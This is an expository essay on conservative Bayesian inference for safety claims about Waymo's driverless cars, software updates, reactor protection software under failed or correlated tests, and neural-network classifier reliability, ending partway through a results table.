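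Other choices limit what the record covers. Waymo includes a crash only if something touched its car, because police records count vehicles that way. The hub would therefore leave out the crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, which the stopped Waymo helped to cause. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record provides little evidence about freeways, where California ordered Waymo to stop operating in November 2026 after two incidents. The calculations also treat the fleet as one unchanging car, although Waymo has updated its software and moved into new cities.

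Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether each version of its software is safe enough to release, and treats the later record as a check on that process. It does not present the hub as proof that its cars are safe enough. The 271 million miles came after the decision to remove the human driver, so that decision had to rest on whatever evidence there was for something like θ.

### Why counts of human takeovers cannot fill the gap

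Deaths are rare, so a more common event is easier to measure. One such event is a disengagement, when the human safety driver in a test car takes over from the software. California requires companies to report how often this happens. Disengagements per mile have generally fallen as the technology has improved.

Zhao and colleagues accept that many disengagements are near misses that engineers can learn from, but they object to using the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, because it depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger, while an inattentive one misses a real hazard, which nobody records if nothing happens. As a car improves, its driver may also trust it more and watch it less closely.

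A falling disengagement rate can be misleading. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles and an alert driver catches 95 of them. The company reports 95 disengagements, and five dangers go unnoticed. After an update, the car gets into 50 dangerous situations, but the driver has relaxed and catches 30. Disengagements have fallen by more than two thirds, while unnoticed dangers have risen from five to 20. A company could also improve its published figures by telling drivers to intervene less.

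Better forecasting would not solve this problem. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted software reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the pattern of past failures, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They could improve the forecasts by correcting the models for their past errors, and they consider the forecasts useful for planning tests. But even when failures are becoming rarer, one bad update could sharply increase the danger, and the forecast would not change until the next failure came unexpectedly early. The trend provides the least information about the latest version, which matters most for safety.

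Disengagement data could still help an assessor to justify θ. The company would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the data and find the hazards that drivers had missed. It would also have to show that the model's high-confidence predictions are right about as often as the model's stated confidence implies. Of many past predictions made with 99% confidence, for instance, about 99% should have come true. Zhao and colleagues say that researchers have rarely tested such models at such high confidence levels. A company also can't collect disengagement data once it removes the safety driver, as Waymo did for all 271 million miles.

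### Is a method that mostly says no any use?

For deaths on public roads, CBI has mostly produced requirements that a developer cannot meet before launch, or cannot meet at all. To counter the impression that CBI is only a way of refusing permission, Zhao and colleagues give an example of a less demanding claim, for vehicles such as farm or industrial machines that work in restricted areas.

They set the engineering goal at one failure in 10,000 miles. If the developer wants to claim no more than one failure in 1,000 miles, and has 90% prior confidence in the goal, the formula gives

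n = ln(2.11) / (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 830 miles

The classical method needs about 3,000 miles. With only 10% prior confidence, CBI would need about 5,700, which is still a manageable test. CBI is not inherently biased against supporting a claim. It also gives a favourable result for Waymo's record on serious injuries, which are more common and where the difference is large.

The example is less convincing as an argument for CBI, because few developers would bother to justify a prior to save 2,200 miles of testing when 3,000 miles would be enough without one. The saving matters more for intermediate claims. To support a claim of one failure in a million miles, a developer with 90% prior confidence of meeting a goal a hundred times better would need about 750,000 failure-free miles instead of 3 million. A small company could save years of testing, provided it had real evidence for the 90%.

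## A new software version: what earlier safe driving can support

A software update can make a driverless car less safe, however many miles the car has already driven. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In December, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered releases from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. These dates suggest, but do not prove, that the August release introduced the fault.

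Suppose version A has driven safely for a long time and version B replaces it. Ignoring A's miles would force the company to start collecting evidence again after every update, but counting them in full would give a bad update credit for A's safe driving. The same problem arises when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

Industries treat evidence from earlier versions differently. The IEC 61508 standard accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. American regulators can approve a medical device through a simpler process if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety "globally at least equivalent". Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, turned such arguments into a formal model. They knew of no case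 where anyone had quantified their confidence that a new system was no worse than the old one.

### Two unknown failure rates

Zhao and colleagues call this confidence φ. Their version of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for changed systems has two unknowns, the death rates of A and B. As before, the assessor has confidence θ that A has met its engineering goal, ε, and believes that neither version's rate can be below a very low floor. The assessor wants to claim that B's rate is no higher than p, and φ is the only belief linking the two versions.

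The worst prior consistent with these beliefs has three points:

| Probability | A's death rate | B's death rate | Does B meet the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ + θ − 1 | At the goal, ε | At the goal, ε | Yes |
| 1 − θ | Just worse than p | Just worse than p | No |
| 1 − φ | At the floor | Just worse than p | No |

In the bottom row, A is almost perfect and B is just bad enough to miss the claim. After A has driven a miles and B has driven b miles, all without a death, the odds that B meets the claim are at least

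(φ + θ − 1) × e^(pb − ε(a + b)) / [(1 − θ) × e^(−pa) + (1 − φ)]

treating the floor as zero. A's safe miles rapidly reduce the first term in the denominator, because a car that only just missed the claim would probably have killed somebody eventually. They do not reduce the second term, since an almost perfect car would be expected to have a clean record.

If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence in B is zero, however far either version drives. This is because all of φ could apply to cases in which A has missed its goal, where being no worse than A would not make B adequate. An assessor with θ = 0.9 therefore needs φ above 0.1, which is easy to meet, but a sceptic with θ = 0.1 needs φ above 0.9.

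### How much new driving does B need?

Zhao and colleagues reuse the figures from their single-version example, in which 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence that a car is as safe as human drivers. They once describe the claim for B as being 100 times safer than humans, but that is the engineering goal, and their formula uses the human death rate as the bound.

With θ at 0.9, the formula gives the following number of deathless miles for B:

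| Confidence that B is no worse (φ) | A has driven nothing | A has driven 69 million miles | A has driven 358 million miles | A has driven 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 79 million | 19 million | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 112 million | 72 million | 18 million | 111 million |
| 0.8 | 194 million | 177 million | 161 million | 258 million |

Zhao and colleagues put the 177 million figure at about 170 million. At Waymo's recent pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, driving 19 million miles would take about five weeks. Driving 177 million would take nearly eleven months, and by then the company would probably have replaced B as well.

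When φ is 1, A's miles count in full towards confidence in a bound for B. But even an assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A can't always treat the two systems as one. Littlewood and colleagues considered an old system with an expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.001. An assessor who used the old system's full prior for the new one, and then saw the new one handle 10,000 demands without failure, would calculate an expected pfd of 0.000083. The worst case is higher, at 0.000138, because the new system might be better than the old one only where the old one was very bad, and just good enough there to survive the tests.

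In the table, when φ is 0.8, B needs 177 million miles even though A has already driven 69 million safely. An assessor who ignored A, but had the same 90% confidence that B had met the engineering goal, would require only 69 million from B. B needs more miles than in that fresh assessment unless φ is above about 0.953.

Surprisingly, a very long clean record for A can also increase the number of miles B must drive. With φ at 0.8, the requirement is lowest when A has driven 358 million miles. Beyond that, the record increasingly favours the bottom row of the prior, in which A is almost perfect and B is inadequate. The increase is small at first, with B needing 167 million miles instead of 161 million after A has driven a billion, but it grows without limit as A's record lengthens.

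### A gap in the stated beliefs

Much of the shortfall comes from different starting assumptions rather than a lack of road miles, which a company would miss if it took the 177 million at face value. The fresh assessment starts with 90% confidence that B has met its goal, whereas the two-version calculation starts only with the weaker assumption that B is probably no worse than A. Zhao and colleagues point this out and suggest comparing the results with and without A's record.

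If the developers built and verified B as carefully as A, the assessor may already have grounds for 90% confidence in both. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) adds this belief to the model. In the example with 69 million miles for A, its formulas reduce B's requirement from 177 million miles to 81 million when φ is 0.8, from 72 million to 47 million when φ is 0.95, and from 19 million to 11 million when φ is 0.99. These reductions require no extra driving, provided the evidence about B already exists.

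Some of the gap therefore comes from the stated beliefs, not the evidence, as it did for the expert who left out a belief that the software might be fault-free. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the idea that B must be inadequate if A is extremely good. They suggest that an absurd worst prior may mean the assessor has overlooked something the evidence implies or mistranslated it into mathematics. But they warn that the prior may also be an extreme version of a reasonable belief, in which case the assessor cannot dismiss it just because the result is unwelcome.

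I think the last possibility deserves more weight than it first seems to.

If A has an exceptional record, it may be an unusually good product of its development process, so B, a retrained replacement from the same process, could easily be worse. The worst prior exaggerates this concern because, under it, B fails to meet the claim every time.

### Improvement however good the old version was

Even with the added belief about B, the requirement is 81 million miles, still more than the 69 million for a fresh assessment. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) attributes this to the worst prior, which now includes a small probability that A fails on every mile while B is excellent. A's first safe mile rules out this possibility, which had counted towards confidence in B, so the assessor becomes slightly less confident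 in B.

They remove both surprises with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor has confidence φ that B is no worse than A, whatever A's true failure rate is. Under the earlier belief, all the doubt about B could fall on the cases where A was nearly perfect. Under the stronger belief, B still has probability φ of being no worse than A in those cases.

They prove that, as A's failure-free record grows without limit, the guaranteed odds that B meets the claim approach

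φ / (1 − φ) × e^(b(p − ε))

This is the single-version formula with φ in place of θ. If φ is at least 0.95, a long enough record for A could support 95% confidence in B with no new driving. In the earlier model with φ at 0.95, B still needed 111 million miles after A had driven 10 billion.

The stronger belief does not help when confidence that the update is an improvement, φ, is too low. With φ at 0.9 the limiting formula gives 69 million miles, the same as a fresh assessment, and with φ at 0.8 it gives 144 million. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues focus on cases where φ is higher than θ, since engineers can often be surer that a change is an improvement than that the original system was good enough. Their 2022 result covers only the limit of a very long record. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, studied unconditional improvement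 more extensively and found that assuming it gives less pessimistic claims in a broad range of practical situations.

### Evidence that an update is no worse

The evidence has to justify the form of the belief as well as the number. Suppose a company builds B with a better development process than it used for A. Its past projects might show that the better process usually produces safer products, but A could be a lucky exception, so that record supports only the earlier, weaker belief. To justify a belief in unconditional improvement, the company needs evidence about the change itself, such as an analysis of both designs showing that B removes some of A's dangerous failures and adds none.

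Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can trigger a protective action. If the monitor works as intended, B can fail dangerously only in situations where A would have failed too. This argument is easier to make for a reactor, where an unnecessary shutdown is usually safe, than for a car, which cannot always stop safely.

A fix for a known fault can fail or introduce new faults, although it too looks like a clear improvement. After the school bus recall updated 3,067 vehicles, the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, began examining an incident of 12 January along with similar ones involving school buses in Austin. A fix that does not fully work may still leave the car no worse than before. Littlewood and colleagues describe a less obvious danger, in which a new component meets its specification more reliably than the old one but the specification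 is wrong for the whole system.

For machine learning, Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation before release, libraries of regression tests (tests that check whether an update has broken something that used to work), and limits on how the software learns. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo already runs each candidate release through a fixed set of simulated scenarios and compares the estimated collisions and serious injuries with its acceptance criteria. To support φ, engineers would also need to compare B with A on the same scenarios. Fewer total collisions would be useful evidence, but B might still crash in situations that A handled safely. Limits on retraining could help if they let engineers show that B behaves exactly like A outside a small set of situations. Engineers would then only have to prove the improvement within that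 set.

A company could also estimate φ from its previous updates. It would need 98 comparable updates in a row that had not reduced safety to justify 99% confidence in the next, according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an unbroken run of successes. Deaths are too rare to show whether an update reduced safety. About eleven weeks separated the August and November releases in the school bus recall, and Waymo's cars would have driven about 22 million miles in that time at the 2 million miles a week that Transport Topics reports. Even a version as dangerous as human drivers would probably drive that far without a death. The company would have to use more frequent events, such as injury crashes, and show that they predict deaths well.

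Doubt also accumulates over a series of updates. If an assessor is 99% confident that each of 20 updates made the car no worse than the version before it, the assessor can justify only 80% confidence from those figures alone that the latest version is no worse than the first. The first version's record would then be worth little on its own. The versions in between have driven miles too, but a model with only two versions cannot include those miles. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe their results as a first step towards handling many changes, including those meant to improve performance rather than safety.

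Small differences in wording can change the answer so much that a company might be tempted to try several beliefs and keep the most favourable. Salako and colleagues call this unethical and dangerous, and insist that the choice depend only on the evidence available beforehand.

### Moving to a new city

When the car stays the same and the city changes, φ is the confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for it. An assessor can build this from the failure rate in each kind of driving condition and the share of miles in that condition. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles in dry weather and ten times per million in heavy rain. In a city where 5% of miles are in heavy rain, the overall rate is

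0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles

In a city where the share is 20%, it is 2.8, nearly twice as high. Moving from the wet city to the dry one would justify a high φ, provided that each kind of weather is equally dangerous in both cities and the assessor has not missed some other difference. A new environment can also contain hazards that the old one lacked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a fault that could lead Waymo's cars to enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Miles on city streets could not have shown how the cars would behave in those zones.

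Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to models, including CBI, that use a single failure rate for all conditions. In an invented example, five cars drive a total of 500 miles without an accident, but about 23% of the driving is in the most dangerous of five conditions, compared with an expected 10%. Popov's model, which treats each condition separately, gives 36% confidence that the accident rate is at most 0.002 per mile, whereas CBI gives 54%. The difference arises partly because Popov treats the 500 miles as evidence of where the cars will drive in future. That would be a mistake if the company had chosen difficult routes for testing.

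The objection is still strong for a move between cities, because a single total doesn't show which conditions the car has driven in. With separate records for each condition, the company in the rain example could see that it had plenty of dry miles but too few wet ones, and limit its new testing to heavy rain.

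## Protection software that fails a test, and tests that are not independent

Software that shuts down a reactor acts only on demand, so engineers can test it one simulated demand at a time. They normally require it to pass every test. In their 2025 paper on conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), Salako and Muhammad worked out what an assessor can still claim if the software fails a test.

Suppose the software has handled k demands correctly and failed on r others. The assessor wants the lowest justified probability that it will handle the next m demands without failure. Writing x for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), Bayes' theorem gives this probability for any particular prior as

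average of xʳ(1 − x)ᵏ⁺ᵐ ÷ average of xʳ(1 − x)ᵏ

where the prior supplies the weights for both averages. CBI reports the smallest value that the assessor's stated beliefs allow.

### How many demands the software must handle

Salako and Muhammad compare CBI with a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In one example, the software must have a probability of 0.9901 of handling the next 46 demands without failure. After k demands with no failures, the uniform prior gives a probability of (k + 1)/(k + m + 1) that the next m demands will also be free of failures. For m = 46, this reaches 0.9901 after 4,602 demands.

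For CBI, they keep only three facts from the uniform prior: the probabilities that the pfd is below y₁, between y₁ and y₂, and above y₂. They set y₁ at 10⁻⁶. The top of the middle range, y₂, is 10⁻⁴ in the main example. The three probabilities are then 0.0001%, 0.0099% and 99.99%. The table gives the total number of demands required, including the failed ones:

| Failures | Uniform prior | CBI with y₂ = 10⁻⁴ |
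|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The published conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) figure for the number of demands required with one failure seems too low. It matches a prior that places the middle 0.0099% of belief at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, but moving that belief to 10⁻⁴ gives a more pessimistic prediction. With that change, the paper's theorem requires about 61,000 demands.

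CBI needs ten times as many failure-free demands because its worst prior puts all of the unfavourable 99.99% of belief at a pfd of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, only slightly worse than the 2.16 × 10⁻⁴ that the requirement allows. It takes tens of thousands of tests to make that value unlikely. The uniform prior spreads the same belief over the whole range, mostly on pfds so high that a few hundred tests rule them out.

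However, an assessor who was 99.99% sure that the pfd was worse than 10⁻⁴ would have little reason to test the software for use in a reactor. Suppose the assessor instead assigns a 10% probability to a pfd below 10⁻⁶, 80% to the middle range and 10% to anything worse. By the same method, the software would need fewer than 300 failure-free demands, or about 9,500 demands if it failed once, which is close to the 9,229 for the uniform prior. The large numbers in the table therefore come from combining a cautious method with very pessimistic beliefs, and a team with good verification evidence should not take them as its target.

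After a failure, engineers will usually want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. With a uniform prior, for example, software that fails on its 4,000th demand needs 4,602 more demands if engineers start again from zero, but 5,229 more if they keep the record.

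### Why one failure can leave no support at all

Suppose an assessor says only that they are 99.9% confident in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or better, and the software then fails once and handles a million other demands correctly. The guaranteed probability that it will handle the next demand is exactly zero, and another billion successes would not change this.

The assessor is 99.9% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ but has not said how far below, so all of that probability could be at a pfd of zero. Software with a pfd of zero cannot fail, so the failure rules out a pfd of zero. That leaves the other 0.1%, which could be at a pfd extremely close to 1. Such software would almost never produce a million successes, but it is the only possibility left in the prior, so Bayes' theorem gives it all the posterior probability.

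Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find the zero too conservative, but call that reaction misguided. They argue that CBI can only be as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow, so the zero reflects an unfavourable conclusion that the evidence does not rule out. To remove the zero, the assessor needs grounds for believing that the software may be very reliable but imperfect, which could explain both the failure and the successes. In the model, this means giving some probability to a pfd between y₁ and y₂, with y₁ above zero and y₂ far below 1.

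The reply is logically sound, but the gap is easier to close than a result of zero suggests. In the table, a belief with a probability of only 0.0099% removes the zero, and almost any assessor who thought the software worth testing could justify that much. So a zero more likely means that somebody left out an obvious belief than that the team needs more tests. Zhao suggests in a doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, that very conservative results can also serve as a warning to engineers and regulators about claims based on less rigorous reasoning. A zero can be such a warning to anyone who wants to dismiss a failure as bad luck without saying what they believe about imperfect software.

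The middle belief must also be good enough for the claim. After any failure, the guaranteed probability of m further successes can never exceed (1 − y₂)ᵐ, because the assessor has given no reason to place the middle belief below y₂. With y₂ at 10⁻⁴ the limit for 46 demands is 99.5%, which leaves room for the required 99.01%. With y₂ at 3 × 10⁻⁴ it is 98.6%, and no amount of testing is enough. The threshold is

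y₂ = 1 − 0.9901^(1/46) ≈ 2.16 × 10⁻⁴

A team above this threshold needs better evidence about imperfect software, such as an analysis showing that any remaining fault could matter only in very rare plant conditions. Without it, further tests would waste the team's time.

Believing that the software is fault-free does not support a claim once the software has failed a test. In another of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor assigns 90% probability to the software being fault-free, 9% to a pfd of up to 10⁻⁶ and 0.9% to one between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. One failure rules out the 90%, and the 9% does not help because the pfd in that range could be arbitrarily close to zero. The guaranteed chance of handling 10,000 more demands without failure can still rise to a limit of 90.5%, but only because of the 0.9%. If the 9% covered pfds up to 10⁻⁵ and the 0.9% covered pfds up to 10⁻³, the limit would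 be 0.0045%. An assessor who wants a claim to hold after a failure has to justify a belief about imperfect software beforehand.

### When tests are not independent

These calculations, like those behind the EPR's test plan, assume that tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next. This is reasonable if demands are rare and the software and its surroundings return to the same state between them, but less so if a failure corrupts the software's memory or if inputs drift slowly through a range that the software cannot handle. Failures then come in clusters separated by long successful runs, so a record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if the tests were independent.

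Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, add this possibility to CBI with a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknowns, the pfd, x, and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure, λ. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, they are positively correlated, and the chance of passing n tests in a row is

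(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

Software with a pfd of 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 independent tests. If nine in ten failures are followed by another (λ = 0.9), the chance rises to 63%. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, and the chance is 99.9%. Software with a pfd just worse than 10⁻⁴ would then have a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

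The assessor only has to decide how likely the tests are to be correlated, not whether they are. Salako and Zhao consider three assessors who start with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or better. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated, meaning that a failure on one test makes a failure on the next less likely. As failure-free tests accumulate, each assessor's guaranteed confidence rises, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. The possibility of negative correlation has no visible effect.

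In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao use a partial prior of 75% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ or better. The table shows the confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or better that their formula guarantees from this prior, for different degrees of suspicion that the tests are positively correlated. The last column instead assumes 75% confidence that the software is fault-free.

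| Failure-free tests | No suspicion | 1% suspicion | 5% suspicion | 1% suspicion, 75% fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 84.6% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96.5% | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 33.6% | 9.2% | 98.7% |

Even good software eventually fails if the tests are independent. With a pfd of 10⁻⁵, it has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests and less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000. Inadequate software whose tests all have the same outcome would nearly always pass. After a long enough clean run, the assessor therefore has more reason to suspect the tests than to trust the software. Fault-free software would also pass every time, so confidence does not fall in the last column, but it never rises above 98.7% because more tests cannot distinguish fault-free software from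 tests that cannot reveal a failure.

Even a very small suspicion that test outcomes are positively correlated can ruin a reliability claim. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the software passes 100,000 tests, which supports a pfd of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence if the tests are independent. With a 0.35% suspicion of positive correlation, the pfd supported at the same confidence rises to 0.1, about 2,100 times worse. This is because, if every test repeats the first outcome, even software with a pfd of 0.1 has a 90% chance of passing them all.

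A failure can help the assessor, because if the software fails one test and passes the others, λ cannot be 1. Confidence can then approach certainty, although this may take an enormous number of further tests. But if the failures are isolated, confidence stays at zero whenever the assessor's suspicion of positive correlation is at least as large as their prior confidence in the engineering goal. Salako and Zhao advise assessors in that position to look for stronger evidence before they start testing.

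### Evidence about the tests

Salako and Zhao name several reasons other than reliability for a clean record. The tests may be easy, the program that generates them may systematically omit the inputs on which the software fails, or the test oracle may miss failures. The assessor has to rule these out with evidence from outside the clean run. Engineers could, for instance, insert known faults into a copy of the software and check that the oracle reports the failures, or compare the generated demands with records from operating plants. To support the claim that the tests are independent, they would also need to show that the test equipment fully resets the software between demands.

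This illustrates well the steering that Zhao and colleagues promised in 2020. A team that looked only at the number of tests might run another 400,000, but spending a few weeks checking the oracle would help far more.

The worst case is extreme, though, and an assessor may be able to justify a milder assumption. Suppose the assessor in the 1% column can show that, even if the tests are correlated, no more than half of failures would be followed by another. Guaranteed confidence after 100,000 tests then rises from 96.5% to 99.97%. An analysis of how the software recovers from errors might support such a limit. That analysis would not cover a broken oracle, which could hide every failure, so the team would still have to check the oracle separately.

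This simple model assumes that the correlation stays the same throughout testing and that each test result depends only on the one before. It therefore cannot represent a software update halfway through, or failures that become more common at certain times of year. Salako and Zhao recommend testing such assumptions in the same way, by moving to a slightly more general model and checking whether the claim still holds.

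### No prior is conservative for every claim

An assessor cannot reuse the worst prior for one question to answer another, which is why Salako and Muhammad call conservatism relative. Even changing the number of future demands makes a difference. The uniform prior requires the same 4,602 failure-free demands for a 99.0% chance of surviving 46 more, a 90.2% chance of surviving 500 more and an 82.2% chance of surviving 1,000 more. For the same three targets, CBI requires 46,861, 49,322 and 51,882 failure-free demands.

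Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the danger with two measures from their work on driverless cars, the confidence that the failure rate is below a required bound and the expected failure rate. For the first, the worst prior puts the doubt just above the bound. For the second, it puts the doubt at a failure rate of roughly one divided by the number of tests, according to an earlier theorem by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011).

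The same formulas work for protection software. Suppose an assessor has 90% prior confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁶ and the claim is 10⁻⁴. In each pair of columns below, the "wrong prior" is the one that is worst for the other measure:

| Failure-free demands | Confidence in 10⁻⁴, correct worst case | Confidence in 10⁻⁴, wrong prior | Expected pfd, correct worst case | Expected pfd, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
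| 1,000 | 90.9% | 96.2% | 0.000040 | 0.000010 |
| 5,000 | 93.7% | 96.2% | 0.0000089 | 0.0000073 |
| 20,000 | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0000030 | 0.0000025 |

The wrong prior is too optimistic in every row. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence would accept the software after 1,000 demands, although the evidence does not justify this until about 7,500. By 20,000 demands, the prior that is worst for the expected pfd has its doubt at a pfd of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which satisfies the claim, so the calculation gives 100% confidence.

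Engineers can make a similar mistake without using CBI if they try to be cautious by widening the range of pfds they consider possible. In *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, Strigini and Wright (2014) prove that, for a given expected pfd, the predicted probability that a system will survive a long period without failure is lowest when the pfd is assumed to be known with certainty. They also point to an American nuclear handbook that treats wider distributions as conservative.

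Suppose one system has a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴, while another has a 99% chance of being fault-free and a 1% chance of having a pfd of 0.01. Both have an expected pfd of 10⁻⁴. Over 10,000 demands, the first has a 37% chance of never failing and the second a 99% chance. But if a regulator requires 99.9% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³, only the first passes. Strigini and Wright note that officials may still prefer the first system because it is more predictable, and they would be blamed if the second turned out to have the pfd of 0.01.

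A disappointing result therefore identifies a gap only if the analyst derived the bound for the claim at issue. Suppose a plant's risk model requires an expected pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. With the beliefs in the last table, the protection software meets this requirement after about 400 failure-free demands. If the assessor instead calculates confidence that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁴, the result after 1,000 demands is 90.9%. A team with a target of 95% will then conclude that it needs about 6,500 more tests, none of which the risk model requires.

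## A neural-network classifier: finding out which evidence is missing

Even a well-trained neural network will misclassify some images, and some images are so ambiguous that people label them differently. An assessor therefore cannot rely on prior confidence that the network is fault-free. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless proposes using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for such networks, with a partial prior based on how engineers built and verified them.

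The prior could come from formal verification. A tool can sometimes prove that no small change to a correctly classified image will alter the network's answer. If the proven regions cover 99.9% of possible inputs, and all inputs are equally likely, the network can misclassify at most 0.1% of them. The assessor would not be fully confident in this bound, because the tool may have faults and the correct label may differ for a changed image. Inputs are also not equally likely in practice. If 5% of the images that a vehicle encounters fall in the unproven 0.1%, the bound rises to 5%.

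In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed a method that takes account of how often each kind of input occurs. They present it partly as a way to get the prior knowledge that the CBI calculations for driverless cars require.

### A target for the network

Their main case study was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. They searched systematically for ways a mission could go wrong, such as the network misidentifying an object and the vehicle then steering too close to it. They arranged these chains of events in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident.

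Engineers can start with an acceptable accident rate at the top of the tree and work down to a limit on the network's misclassification rate. Suppose they could accept 15 collisions per 100,000 encounters with an object, and sonar would independently prevent 99 in 100 of the collisions that misclassification would otherwise cause. The network could then misclassify up to 1.5% of objects. Each encounter counts once, when the object first comes into view, because successive video frames of the same object are not independent tests.

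Dong and colleagues never set such a limit. They wanted to compare the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but lacked data on how safely people do this work, and urged the industry to collect it. This was the first piece of missing evidence, and testing the network could not have supplied it.

### Combining frequency and error

The method divides the possible inputs into cells and estimates two quantities for each: its frequency in real use, f, and the probability that the network misclassifies an input from it, m. Adding up f × m over all the cells gives the overall misclassification probability. If the estimates are independent, each cell adds this much to the variance of the total:

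f² × var(m) + m² × var(f) + var(f) × var(m)

An invented example with four broad cells shows how this works. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Condition | Share of objects met | Tests | Errors | Contribution to overall error | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water, close | 70% ± 2% | 4,000 | 4 | 0.07% | 1% |
| Clear water, distant | 20% ± 2% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.20% | 4% |
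| Murky water, day | 9% ± 2% | 60 | 3 | 0.45% | 65% |
| Murky water, night | 1% ± 0.5% | 20 | 6 | 0.30% | 30% |

The estimated overall error is 1.02%, with an upper bound of 1.70% at 97.5% confidence, so the evidence does not support the 1.5% target. Suppose the team can afford 600 more tests, and errors continue at the same rate in each condition:

| Where the team runs the 600 tests | New upper bound |
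|---|---|
| Clear water, close | 1.70% |
| Murky water, night | 1.66% |
| In proportion to real use | 1.59% |
| Murky water, day | 1.49% |

Only the last choice meets the target. The network's error rate is most uncertain at night, but the formula multiplies that uncertainty by the square of night's frequency, which is very small. Tests help most in a cell that is fairly common and has an uncertain error rate.

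After those tests, nearly 40% of the remaining variance would come from not knowing how often the vehicle meets objects in murky water at night. The team could reduce this uncertainty by logging missions, without labelling any images. Measuring all four frequencies five times more precisely would lower the bound to 1.32%.

If the target were 1%, more tests would probably not help, because the estimate itself is 1.02%. The team would have to improve the network or restrict its use. Keeping the vehicle out of murky water at night would reduce the estimate to 0.73%.

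### From four cells to real images

Real cells have to be much smaller, so that everything in a cell has the same true label. Dong and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, points in a square that the network had to sort into two classes. They measured the smallest distance between points with different labels and made the cells slightly smaller than that, which gave 62,500 cells. They estimated the frequencies by smoothing the collected data, then drew random points from each cell and counted the network's errors.

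To count errors, the researchers needed the true label of each cell. If a cell contained labelled data, they used the label from that data. If the labels conflicted, they assumed that the network always failed in that cell. If there were no labels, they took the network's own majority answer as the truth.

This approach is impossible for photographs. Each underwater image consists of 196,608 numbers, and if the range of each were divided in two, the number of cells would be over 59,000 digits long. The researchers instead used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated frequencies from those, and tested small regions around randomly selected images they already had.

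### Results from 2021

The table compares the resulting estimates with the ordinary error rate on test data. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. Adversarial training means training the network on images altered to fool it.

| Data and training | Error on test data | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
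| Artificial points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
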